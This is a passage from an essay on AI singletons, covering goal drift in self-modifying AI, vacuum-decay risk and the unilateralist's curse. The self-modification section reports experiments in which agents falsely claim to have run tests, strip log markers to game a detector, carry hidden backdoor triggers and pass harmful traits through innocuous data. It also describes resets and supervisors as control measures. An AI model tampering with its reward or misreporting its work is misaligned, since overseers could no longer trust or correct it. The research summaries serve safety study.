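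Omohundro thought the remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. A chess machine that tries to increase its recorded number of wins can simply change the record, but one that wants to win games gains nothing by doing so. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) similarly argues that the delusion box matches the experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres of their brains, but only for agents that have a reward signal. This remedy seems sound as far as it goes, but it brings back de Blanc's problem, because a goal about the world depends on the system's current theory of the world. A singleton's designers would have to choose which of the two dangers to manage.

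### Successors that pass every test

A successor's goals may also differ from the original's only in situations that no test has covered. Suppose a singleton trains a new planner to protect people, and the planner learns to protect anything with a heartbeat. In a billion simulated emergencies, the two rules lead to the same action. Centuries later, some people move their minds into computers, and the planner treats them as files it may delete to save space.

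More tests of the same kind would not have found the difference, and some situations are impossible to test at all. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a successor that behaves badly only when it sees the factors of a particular very large number. The factors are easy to check once somebody has them, but the testers cannot calculate them in any reasonable time, so they can never give the successor the input that would expose it. This successor intends to deceive. An accidental fault would rarely be so well hidden, but the testers would have less idea where to look for it.

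### Evidence from today's systems

Researchers already build programs that modify themselves, though none has the powers of a singleton. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system starts with one AI agent that writes code, lets it rewrite its own program, and tests the result on programming tasks. Every version that runs and can still edit code goes into an archive, from which the system picks the parents of later versions. The success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and from 14 to 31 percent on a second benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from better tools and instructions.

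Some of the system's agents had been claiming to have run tests that they had never run. In one experiment, the researchers built a detector that relied on markers in the agent's log, and asked the system to reduce these false claims. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers. It had tampered with its own reward much as Ring and Orseau predicted, although it was far from an ideal agent. The researchers caught it because they were outside the system and could read its code. Agents also could not alter the rules for keeping versions and choosing parents.

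*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that raise further questions about testing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the success of its descendants. Its designers had found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so a test of one generation may reveal little about later ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so it has no pause between changing itself and acting, which is when a careful singleton would test the change.

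Drift can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training. In a similar experiment, the first model had learned to give harmful answers. The copy trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to about one in ten ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

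The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different starting points. Cloud and colleagues proved that when teacher and student share a starting point, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes cannot move the student away from the teacher. A singleton that trained its successors from a single lineage would have this arrangement, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the problem. The same mechanism also passes on good traits, so it might help a sound system keep its goals from one generation to the next, but it becomes dangerous after something has gone wrong with a teacher.

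*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shuai Shao and colleagues, examined four ways in which agents change themselves as they learn from experience: retraining, storing memories, making tools and reorganising their work. One coding agent refused about 99 percent of harmful requests at first, but only about 54 percent after it had built up a memory of its past work. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to relax its standards. A customer-service agent could also learn from its memory that refunds earned good ratings, and start refunding people who had not asked for it.

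*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues more generally that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, stay completely isolated from human input and keep its safety unchanged. If each generation learns only from the last, information about the original values can be permanently lost. This applies directly to a singleton that learns only from itself, but much less to one that keeps an exact record of its original goals and checks each generation against it, provided that it can still interpret the record correctly.

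All of these experiments used language models, which store whatever goals they have across billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. A superintelligence might design successors whose goals are stored separately from everything else, so that learning new facts would not change them. Finnveden and colleagues consider this possible, but point out that human minds, our only example of general intelligence, seem to mix their values with their habits and beliefs.

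### Four countermeasures

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several defences for an institution whose AI systems may drift. The simplest is to reset each system often to a thoroughly tested state, which stops errors from accumulating. In the earlier calculation, a system that inherits every change has a 63 percent chance of corrupted goals after a million generations. If every generation instead starts from the same sound original, some generation will probably still go wrong, but the chance that the current one has done so stays at one in a million.

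A reset protects the goals only if the original is sound and the corrupted generation does nothing irreversible before it is replaced. It also discards whatever the system has learned. Formation Research, which studies how harmful regimes might become permanent, suggests restarts as a way to *break* an AI system's control, because the restarted system would no longer fit the world around it. An institution could avoid this mismatch by restarting a few systems at a time and letting them relearn what they need. But if the goals changed because of something the system needs to know, relearning it would change them again.

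A second defence is supervision by systems that know less. A researcher may have to think about a dangerous subject for years, while a copy that has spent much less time on it approves or rejects each result. This supervisor avoids most of the material that might have changed the researcher's goals. If, after a fair summary, it is sure that the researcher has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats this as a sign of drift.

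An ignorant supervisor may also be unable to tell drift from discovery. Suppose the institution has always released a certain gas to keep the climate stable, and a researcher finds that in another century the gas will poison the oceans. A supervisor that has not studied the subject may see a proposal to abandon the policy as disloyalty. If the institution resets the researcher to protect its goals, it keeps a policy that will ruin them. The danger is greatest when the correct conclusion is long and technical and contradicts what the original systems believed.

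Majority votes deal with random drift. If five copies of the AI act as judges, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have drifted is about one in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the judges the same facts in different orders and letting them discuss the result, which would expose a judgement that depended on the order. Votes do not help when one argument misleads every copy in the same way.

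As a last resort, an institution that feared drift enough could refuse to investigate philosophical questions, train weak systems to recognise and avoid troublesome arguments, and in the extreme halt technological progress too. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even values that would fall apart on reflection could remain stable in this way. Of the four defences, this one also does the most to preserve mistakes, because the institution might refuse to study whether its goals make sense or to develop a technology that would reveal a latent fault.

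### Freezing or improving

A singleton has to choose between keeping its old faults and risking new ones. If hidden faults give a system that never modifies itself a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying itself each century, the risk over a million years is about 10 percent. If each update halves the remaining risk per century but has some chance of introducing a fatal error when installed, the system should keep updating as long as the next update removes more risk than it adds.

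| Risk from each update | Best number of updates | Total risk over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | about 4 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | about 10 percent |

When updates are fairly safe, a singleton's best policy is to make a few early and then stop. Making no updates is best only if updating is very dangerous, and updating forever is never best over a fixed period unless the updates become safer. A singleton that will last longer should make more updates, because each improvement has more time to produce benefits that outweigh its risk.

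The calculation assumes that the system knows both hazards, but the system probably knows neither. It cannot count faults it hasn't found, and it estimates the risk of an update using the same understanding of its own design that produced the update. The calculation also assumes that a frozen system faces a constant hazard. That hazard may rise as the world changes, for example as mines run out or the sun grows brighter.

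Ring and Orseau show how excessive caution can make this worse. They describe an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, and an action that might cause the environment to delete that code briefly. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it never tries the action again. If the danger has passed, or never existed, the agent will not find out, even when the action would have taught it something it needed to survive.

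## Vacuum decay and other physics experiments that could not be undone

A few physics experiments might be so dangerous that a singleton should not try them even once, although an agent that never retries a dangerous action may miss something it needs. If empty space is unstable, the wrong experiment could start a change that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys every backup copy in its path. Physicists call this vacuum decay, and it is the clearest candidate for a hazard that could not be contained. Nobody knows whether it is possible, and no evidence suggests that any existing or planned research facility could cause it.

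### How a bubble forms

Modern physics describes the world as fields that fill all of space. Particles are small disturbances in these fields, and the vacuum is the state of the fields when nothing disturbs them. A metastable vacuum is stable against small disturbances but could change to a state of lower energy, much as a ball in a hollow on a hillside could roll to the valley if something pushed it over the edge. The masses of particles depend on the state of the vacuum, so atoms as we know them would probably not survive the change.

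Quantum fields can also cross the barrier without a push, by tunnelling. The physicist Sidney Coleman worked out in 1977 how this would happen. A tiny bubble of the lower-energy state appears at one place and then either collapses or grows. Let σ be the energy stored in each unit of area of the bubble's wall, and ε the energy released by each unit of volume that changes state. A bubble of radius R then has energy

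E = 4πσR² − (4/3)πεR³

The wall's cost grows with the square of the radius and the interior's gain with the cube, so the wall dominates in a small bubble. The energy rises until R = 2σ/ε and falls after that. A bubble smaller than this shrinks and disappears, while a larger one releases energy by growing. A bubble that forms by tunnelling has no outside source of energy, so its total energy must be zero, and that gives a critical radius of

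R = 3σ/ε

The formula holds when the wall is thin compared with the bubble. According to *Vacuum stability in Geometric Trinity of Gravity* (2026), this happens when the energy gap between the two states is much smaller than the height of the barrier between them.

The expected number of bubbles per unit of volume and time is A·e^(−B). In the thin-wall case, B = 27π²σ⁴/(2ε³), in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal one. Because B is in the exponent, small changes in σ or ε can change the rate enormously. If B is 1,000, e^(−B) is about 10^-434. Doubling σ multiplies B by 16 and reduces e^(−B) to about 10^-6949.

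Once a bubble forms, its wall accelerates, reaching 99.995 percent of the speed of light by the time the bubble is a hundred times its original size. Light from the bubble's formation would reach an observer ahead of the wall by only about the time light takes to cross the original bubble, which is far too short for any warning.

In 1980, Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation and found that it can prevent decay altogether. If our vacuum has zero energy and the other state has slightly less, no bubble can form when ε is below 6πGσ², where G is the gravitational constant. When a bubble does form, its interior soon collapses under its own gravity, so no new kind of matter or life could last inside it.

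### What the Standard Model implies

The Standard Model describes all known particles and forces except gravity. In this theory, the Higgs field gives other particles their mass, and the stability of the vacuum depends on how strongly that field acts on itself. This strength, called the self-coupling λ, changes with energy. The mass of the Higgs particle sets the starting value of λ, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it as the energy rises. If λ becomes negative, a very strong Higgs field has less energy than the vacuum we live in.

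Physicists measure these energies in GeV, where 1 GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), a review, puts the point where λ crosses zero near 10^10 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at 13,600 GeV, so predicting an unstable vacuum requires extrapolating the theory to energies almost a million times higher than any collider has reached.

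The thin-wall formula does not apply to the Higgs field, because the drop beyond the barrier is not small. Instead, B is approximately 8π²/(3|λ|), or about 2,600 when λ is about −0.01. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 10^-871 bubbles per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube 3.3 billion light-years across. At that rate, the chance that a bubble has formed anywhere in the observable universe since the Big Bang is below 10^-865.

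This estimate is very uncertain. Changing the strength of the strong nuclear force by one standard error moves the exponent up by 209 or down by 330, and doing the same with the top quark's mass moves it up by 175 or down by 253. Baratella and colleagues also found that earlier papers had miscounted one type of field fluctuation. Correcting the mistake raised the estimated probability of decay by a factor of a million, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

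Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, had estimated the universe's expected lifetime at 10^161 years, with 95 percent confidence that it exceeds 10^65 years. Baratella and colleagues' rate implies about 10^227 years, ignoring the expansion of space. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^66 but are consistent, because uncertainty in the measurements changes the estimated lifetime by about that much. On either estimate, spontaneous decay would not threaten a singleton that hoped to last a trillion years.

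### The newest measurements

The Higgs mass is no longer a serious source of doubt about whether the vacuum is stable. *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) gives 125.13 ± 0.15 GeV. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the mass would have to be about 127.85 GeV for the vacuum to be stable if everything else stayed the same.

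The top quark's mass is harder to determine. Most direct measurements reconstruct the particle from its decay products and calibrate the result against a computer simulation. The result is the simulation's mass setting, which may differ by 0.5 to 1 GeV from the "pole mass" that the stability calculation uses. Physicists can also infer the pole mass from how often collisions produce top quarks. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, the vacuum is absolutely stable if the pole mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The table compares three estimates with that limit.

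| Source of the estimate | Pole mass (GeV) | Distance from the limit, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| CMS experiment at the LHC | 170.5 ± 0.8 | 1.1 below |
| Particle Data Group average | 172.1 ± 0.6 | 0.8 above |
| Ball and colleagues | 172.81 ± 0.26 | 2.6 above |

The last and most precise of these comes from *A Determination of the Top Mass from a Global PDF Analysis* (Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman, 2026), which fits the top quark's mass together with the strength of the strong force and the internal structure of the proton. It favours a metastable vacuum but does not settle the question.

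The CMS top mass seems to favour stability, but Hiller and colleagues calculated that it points to a metastable vacuum, though only by 1.5 standard errors, when combined with CMS's own estimate of the strong force. In the same analysis, CMS found a weaker strong force than other experiments do, which lowers the top mass limit for a stable vacuum to about 169.3 GeV. When Hiller and colleagues took the simulation-based mass at face value, the evidence against stability rose to 5.1 standard errors. The conclusion therefore depends on which top mass is the right one to use. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) likewise concludes that current measurements cannot rule out stability.

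Nobody has measured the self-coupling with any precision. *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) finds only that it lies between −1.5 and 6.5 times the predicted value. Physicists instead infer λ from the Higgs mass, assuming that the Standard Model is right and that no unknown particle changes how λ varies at higher energies. A new particle that interacts with the Higgs field could make the vacuum stable, or make it unstable in some other way.

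### Could particle collisions trigger decay?

If the vacuum is metastable, enough energy in the right place might push it over the barrier. To reach 10^10 GeV with magnets like the LHC's, an accelerator ring would need a radius about four and a half times that of the Sun. Even a ring that size would be unworkable, because the particles would radiate away too much energy as they turned. A singleton with the resources of a solar system might build a straight accelerator instead.

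A collision with enough energy may still not trigger vacuum decay, because the energy must also take the right form. A critical bubble is a smooth change in the Higgs field across a region, equivalent to a very large number of Higgs particles moving in step. When two particles collide, their energy goes into products that fly apart immediately, and the chance that they produce such a coordinated group is exponentially small. Kuznetsov and Tinyakov calculated in 1997, for a simplified field theory, that the chance stays exponentially small at energies well above the height of the barrier.

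Other metastable systems are easier to destabilize. A bubble chamber, a type of particle detector, contains liquid heated beyond its boiling point, and a single charged particle leaves enough heat along its path to make the liquid boil there. This happens because the liquid traps the heat, whereas the products of a collision in empty space escape. A machine that focused many particles on one point, or shaped the field directly, would partly avoid this obstacle to triggering decay. Nobody knows how to build one, and the theoretical results on two-particle collisions provide little information about it.

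### Small black holes as seeds

Water vapour condenses more easily on a speck of dust than in clean air, and Ruth Gregory, Ian Moss and Benjamin Withers argued in 2014 that a black hole could similarly help a vacuum bubble to form. In their calculation, B depends on how much entropy the black hole loses when the bubble appears around it. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, so a very small one has little entropy to lose, and B can be small too.

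Later papers by Gregory, Moss and Philipp Burda applied this to the Higgs field. Black holes slowly evaporate, and the smallest evaporate fastest. The three physicists concluded that a black hole in the last stage of evaporation would probably trigger vacuum decay before it disappeared. If they are right and the early universe produced small black holes that have since evaporated, vacuum decay should already have destroyed the universe. So either there were no such black holes, the vacuum is stable, or the calculation is wrong.

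Other physicists have challenged the calculation, and much of the dispute is about the state of the fields around the black hole. The original method treats them roughly as if the black hole sat in a bath of heat at its own temperature, but a lone black hole in cold space only gives off radiation. In 2021, Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov used a simplified model with one dimension of space and found that decay is exponentially slower around a lone black hole. A hot enough black hole could still trigger decay quickly in their model, but they suspected that this would not happen in real space. Alessandro Strumia argued in 2022 that black holes do not cause rapid Higgs decay at all.

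The critics' argument looks stronger because an isolated black hole is the realistic case, but nobody has completed an equally careful calculation for the real Higgs field. Whether a singleton could safely make a small black hole depends on the result. With gravity as we know it, the singleton would need to concentrate around 10^19 GeV in a tiny space, about a million billion times the energy of an LHC collision. That is far beyond human ability, but perhaps not beyond a civilisation that commands the output of many stars.

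### What physicists think

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, report what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on this question. They approached 105 researchers with expertise in quantum field theory and cosmology, and 20 replied. Ten of the respondents were professors, and 17 had published on vacuum decay.

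On average, the respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 percent, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven people answered between 70 and 95 percent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability given the measured masses. Seven answered between 0 and 10 percent, mostly because they expect the Standard Model to fail at very high energies. The other six answered 50 percent, many of them to mean that nobody can know. In their explanations, 14 of the 20 accepted that the Standard Model predicts metastability but disagreed about how far to trust it.

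The survey then asked how likely "arbitrarily advanced technology" would be able to reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven people answered zero. Four argued that decay would already have happened during the universe's long and violent history. Three thought the energy required was too high or quantum field theory did not allow it. Two thought an experiment could act only locally and would not affect the Higgs vacuum.

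Five respondents answered between 90 and 100 percent. They reasoned that a sufficiently motivated civilisation can eventually do anything the laws of physics permit, and they mentioned artificial black holes and accelerators as large as the Sun or able to reach the energy scale of quantum gravity. Their argument is too broad as stated. The laws of physics also permit a broken glass to reassemble itself, but even an advanced technology might not be able to make the original shards do this on command. The argument that decay would already have happened is also incomplete, because it covers only things that nature has done.

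Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8 percent for this question, but this conflicts with their other figures, so at least one published number must be wrong. They report that five of the 20 people gave answers of at least 90 percent, one answered 50 percent and one answered 10 percent. Those seven answers alone would put the mean at 25.5 percent or higher. The reported standard deviation of 42 points is also too large for 20 answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 18.8.

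The sample is too small to be strong evidence anyway. If one of the 20 respondents changed their answer from 0 to 100, the mean would rise by five points. The 11 answers of zero would be compatible with anything from about a third to three quarters of all experts giving that answer, even if the sample had been random, which it was not. Some physicists declined because they feared that the media would present the survey as a warning about current experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear may have led some respondents to lower their estimates. *Vacuum Decay*, the team's online account of the survey, adds that Chinese scientists could not open the form, and that the mean for the second question was higher, at 36.3 percent, among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly.

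The survey question was also whether technology could start decay *reliably*, while a singleton worried about accidents needs to know whether an experiment has even a one-in-a-million chance of starting it. Someone who answered zero might still think a freak accident possible. The product of the two means, about 9 percent, is therefore not a sound estimate of the probability that a future civilisation could destroy itself in this way. The survey does show that experts disagree widely, so a system that took its physics from the human literature would not find a settled answer there.

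### The argument from cosmic rays

The respondents who thought that decay would already have happened drew on an argument that Piet Hut and Martin Rees published in 1983. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and the most energetic carry about 10^11 GeV. When one of these hits a proton at rest, around 430,000 GeV is available to make new particles, some 30 times as much as in an LHC collision. Very rarely, two such cosmic rays meet head-on in deep space, making around 10^11 GeV available, which is above the energy at which λ may turn negative.

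A bubble from any of these collisions would have expanded at nearly the speed of light. Since we are still here, no collision has started one close enough to have reached us by now. Hut and Rees concluded that accelerators in the foreseeable future would be safe, because collisions at higher energies have already occurred in nature.

Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Frank Wilczek and Jack Sandweiss used a similar argument in 2000 to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. They estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had taken place in that region of space and time, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If 10^47 collisions have caused no disaster, one can be 95 percent confident that the chance of disaster per collision is below about 3 × 10^-47, which puts the chance for the collider's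 ten years below about 6 × 10^-36. Gold nuclei are heavier than iron nuclei, so the comparison is not exact, but the margin for error is large.

The argument is strong because it barely depends on theory. The collisions have happened even if the Standard Model is wrong at high energies or somebody has miscalculated a tunnelling rate. That makes the argument a useful second safeguard against the flawed risk calculations that Ord and colleagues warned about.

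Jaffe and colleagues also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. This combination is theoretically unlikely, and a hot collision is unlikely to produce a large, cold lump. The Moon's survival is further evidence against the danger, since cosmic rays have struck its bare surface for more than four billion years.

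The comparison with the Moon is imperfect because a strangelet made by a cosmic-ray strike would hurtle through the Moon and might break up before doing any damage, whereas one made in a collider could be moving slowly. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this in 1999 by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space, which should sometimes produce slow strangelets. Stars would sweep these up and explode, but astronomers see far too few explosions for this to happen often.

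A strangelet might consume a planet, but it would not spread through empty space, so a singleton with sites on other planets would survive and learn from the loss.

### Would anyone be here to notice?

One objection to arguing from survival is that observers always find that their own region has survived, whether vacuum decay is rare or common. If it had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to count cosmic rays. Survival alone therefore seems to provide no evidence about the rate. This bias, which arises because some outcomes leave no one to observe them, is called an observer-selection effect.

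The objection matters much less for strangelets. Astronomers can see other moons and stars, and would notice if strangelets were destroying them. They can't check for vacuum decay in the same way, because the bubble wall would arrive almost together with the light from it.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom answered the objection in a 2005 paper in *Nature*, using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, planets that formed late would have had to survive longer before producing observers, and most would have been destroyed first. Nearly all observers would then find themselves on planets that formed early.

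If a disaster destroys everything in a region once every half a billion years on average, planets that form later are less likely to produce observers. Compared with a planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang, one that formed nine billion years after it needs its region to escape disaster for an extra four billion years, assuming both take the same time to produce observers. The chance of that is e^-8, or about 1 in 3,000. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with many similar planets. From this and estimates of when planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

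This bound also covers other natural catastrophes that would sterilise a planet, and it limits the risk from experiments that copy nature. If a type of collision happens naturally at least a thousand times as often as a collider produces it, the collider's risk is below one in a trillion per year. The reasoning treats the Earth as a random pick from all planets with observers, an assumption some philosophers dispute. It also depends on estimates of planet formation that may be wrong.

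A guarantee of at most one catastrophe per billion years is also far weaker than the figure that ignored observer selection. It would satisfy people deciding whether to switch on a collider, but a singleton that hoped to last a trillion years would need a much stronger one. At that rate, the expected number of catastrophes in a trillion years is a thousand, so the singleton would almost certainly be destroyed. It could not rely on its own past survival as evidence that the danger was rarer.

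Some readers of *Vacuum Decay* argued that nobody needs to worry about decay. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and nobody could experience the branches where the vacuum decays. Others replied that the same reasoning would make it acceptable to step into a machine that kills its user on the toss of a coin. The argument is even less reassuring for a singleton whose goals concern its domain, since those goals would fail in every branch where the domain is destroyed.

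### Experiments that nature has never performed

The cosmic-ray argument applies to an experiment only if something at least as dangerous has already happened in nature. Ordinary colliders easily meet this condition, but other experiments might not, even at lower energies. A machine that brought thousands of energetic particles together at one point in a coordinated pattern would create conditions that random cosmic-ray collisions almost never produce. The same is true of a device that drove the Higgs field itself, as a laser drives the electromagnetic field.

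Small black holes are another gap. Black holes that form from dying stars are common, but they take more than 10^60 years to evaporate. Only black holes left over from the early universe could be small enough to have evaporated by now, and nobody has confirmed that any existed. If none did, a civilisation that made a small black hole would be the first to test whether an evaporating one triggers vacuum decay.

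The vacuum survived the hot early universe, when particles constantly collided at very high energies, which is evidence that some of these cases are safe. But cosmologists do not know how hot the universe became, and a hot plasma differs from a deliberate arrangement of fields. Heat also changes the shape of the barrier that keeps a vacuum from decaying, so a vacuum could survive a hot period and still be vulnerable to a coordinated push in cold space.

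Novelty alone does not make an experiment dangerous. Laboratories already cool gases to within a billionth of a degree of absolute zero, far colder than any known natural place. No plausible theory connects a cold gas to the decay of the Higgs vacuum, so the experiment is no more worrying than dropping a pencil. Small black holes and coordinated high-energy fields could conceivably cause a disaster, but no current or planned facility comes close to producing them.

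### What a careful superintelligence could do

A singleton could begin with measurements that carry no known risk. Hiller and colleagues estimate that measuring the top quark's mass to within 0.2 to 0.3 GeV, or the strength of the strong force to within about 0.00065, would be enough to establish that the Standard Model's vacuum is not stable, if the central values do not change. According to Ball and colleagues, the planned high-luminosity version of the LHC should reach about 0.2 GeV for the top quark, and a future electron-positron collider could be much more precise. Cosmic rays reach far higher energies than any of these colliders would.

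Better measurements would not settle whether the real vacuum is metastable, because unknown particles might change the answer. Ten of the survey's respondents said that progress depends on theory beyond the Standard Model. A superintelligence might find such a theory, but testing it directly could require the energies that the singleton is wary of. It would then have to look for indirect evidence, for example in cosmic ray collisions or traces of the early universe.

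The superintelligence could also study vacuum decay in analogue systems. In 2024 a group led by researchers in Trento, Italy, reported seeing bubbles form in a metastable superfluid of sodium atoms, at rates that fitted the theory of false vacuum decay. Such experiments are useful because, as Andreassen and colleagues point out, tunnelling rates in quantum field theory are nearly impossible to measure. They test the mathematics of bubble formation and might show whether a coordinated push or an impurity speeds it up. They cannot show whether the vacuum of our universe is metastable, because the atoms obey the same equations only approximately and the experiments do not probe how the Higgs field behaves at high energies.

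The singleton could abstain from the suspicious experiments. It would lose some knowledge of physics, and perhaps a source of energy or a useful technology. Delaying the experiments for further study would sacrifice less. A one-in-a-billion risk of destroying a domain that would otherwise last a trillion years is an expected loss of a thousand years, so a century of study would be worthwhile if it removed more than a tenth of the risk. Abstaining is also easier for one controller than for many actors who could each trigger decay. Like supervision, though, abstaining works only against dangers that the system recognises.

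The remaining option is to spread out so far that a single bubble could not reach every settlement. A bubble cannot outrun light, and because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no signal leaving Earth today will ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away. Ships could not reach those galaxies either, but two fleets that left in opposite directions could settle galaxies too far apart for anything to pass between them again. After that, a bubble that began in one settlement would never reach the other.

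This protection would end the singleton's unity, because settlements that cannot exchange signals cannot act as one agency. On Bostrom's definition, each would become a separate singleton. Any region safe from a bubble is also too far away to see it, so the survivors would never learn that a distant settlement had destroyed itself, or how. If every settlement had inherited the same mistaken theory of the vacuum, each might eventually run the same experiment.

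## One controller or many: which dangers each makes worse

Whether one controller is safer than many depends on the kind of catastrophe. Settlements that all inherit the same mistaken theory may destroy themselves one after another. But if settlements think for themselves and any of them could start vacuum decay, the safety of all of them depends on the most careless one.

### Local and uncontainable hazards

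If a local hazard destroys nine of ten centres, the tenth can restore them. But if a hazard can't be contained, one careless centre can destroy everything, even if the other nine behave perfectly.

Whether a disaster stays local depends partly on how much territory a civilisation occupies. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts dangers by how far they could reach. An asteroid impact or a botched attempt to cool the climate could end a civilisation that lives on one planet, but people on other planets would survive. A supernova could harm several neighbouring star systems. Only a few proposed dangers could destroy a civilisation that filled the galaxy, such as vacuum decay, or machines that copy themselves and attack every inhabited world they find. Stone includes strange matter among them because he thinks a planet that turned into it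 would scatter fragments that convert other planets. If few fragments reached another planet, strange matter would remain a local hazard.

Spreading out turns some uncontainable hazards into local ones, which is the main safety argument for having many centres. It doesn't help with hazards that no distance can contain, and it may create more opportunities to trigger them.

### The unilateralist's curse

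Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why several well-meaning agents can be more dangerous than one. Suppose each agent can take an action that affects everybody, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, most of them will probably see this, but it still goes ahead if just one overestimates its value badly enough. The group will therefore act too often, even though none of its members is selfish or biased.

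One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but did not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Let V be the true value of the action and N the number of agents. Each agent's estimate is V plus an error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. An agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one when the error is larger than −V. The chance that at least one agent does so is

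1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each agent then has a 16 percent chance of thinking the action is beneficial. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty.

Agents can lift the curse by sharing their evidence, or by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In a model where the true values of possible actions are spread evenly around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. Agents can also agree on who decides. One rule in the paper lets only the tallest person act. It works nearly as well as the higher thresholds, although it offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. A singleton resembles this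 rule, except that the most powerful agent decides instead of the tallest.

The table shows the chance that five agents take the harmful action in the example under different rules, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Any one agent may act | 58 percent |
| One agent decides for all | 16 percent |
| A majority decides | 3 percent |
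| The group acts on its average estimate | 1.3 percent |
| All five must agree | 0.01 percent |

Giving the decision to one agent removes most of the curse, but five agents who bind themselves to a vote do much better. This advantage disappears if all five always make the same error, as with votes among identical copies, because every rule in the table then gives 16 percent.

Requiring unanimity lets one mistaken agent block a good action. If the action's value were +1 instead of −1, all five agents would agree to it only 42 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

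They also concede that history does not clearly support conformity, since dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasizes this concession. But history is a poor guide to uncontainable hazards, because somebody always survived the actions it records, and other people could often limit or reverse the damage. The record is a good reason to tolerate mavericks when the worst outcome is local, but it offers little reassurance about an experiment that could destroy everything.

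### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general argument for central control. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

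Bostrom imagines a world where anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 bombers among eight billion people. He concludes that only constant surveillance and rapid policing could save civilisation in that world.

Weapons that are easy to make are only one of the vulnerabilities he describes. A technology might also give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or lead millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster. A world government could forbid the attack and regulate the harmful acts. A singleton with enough surveillance could deal with all of these dangers.

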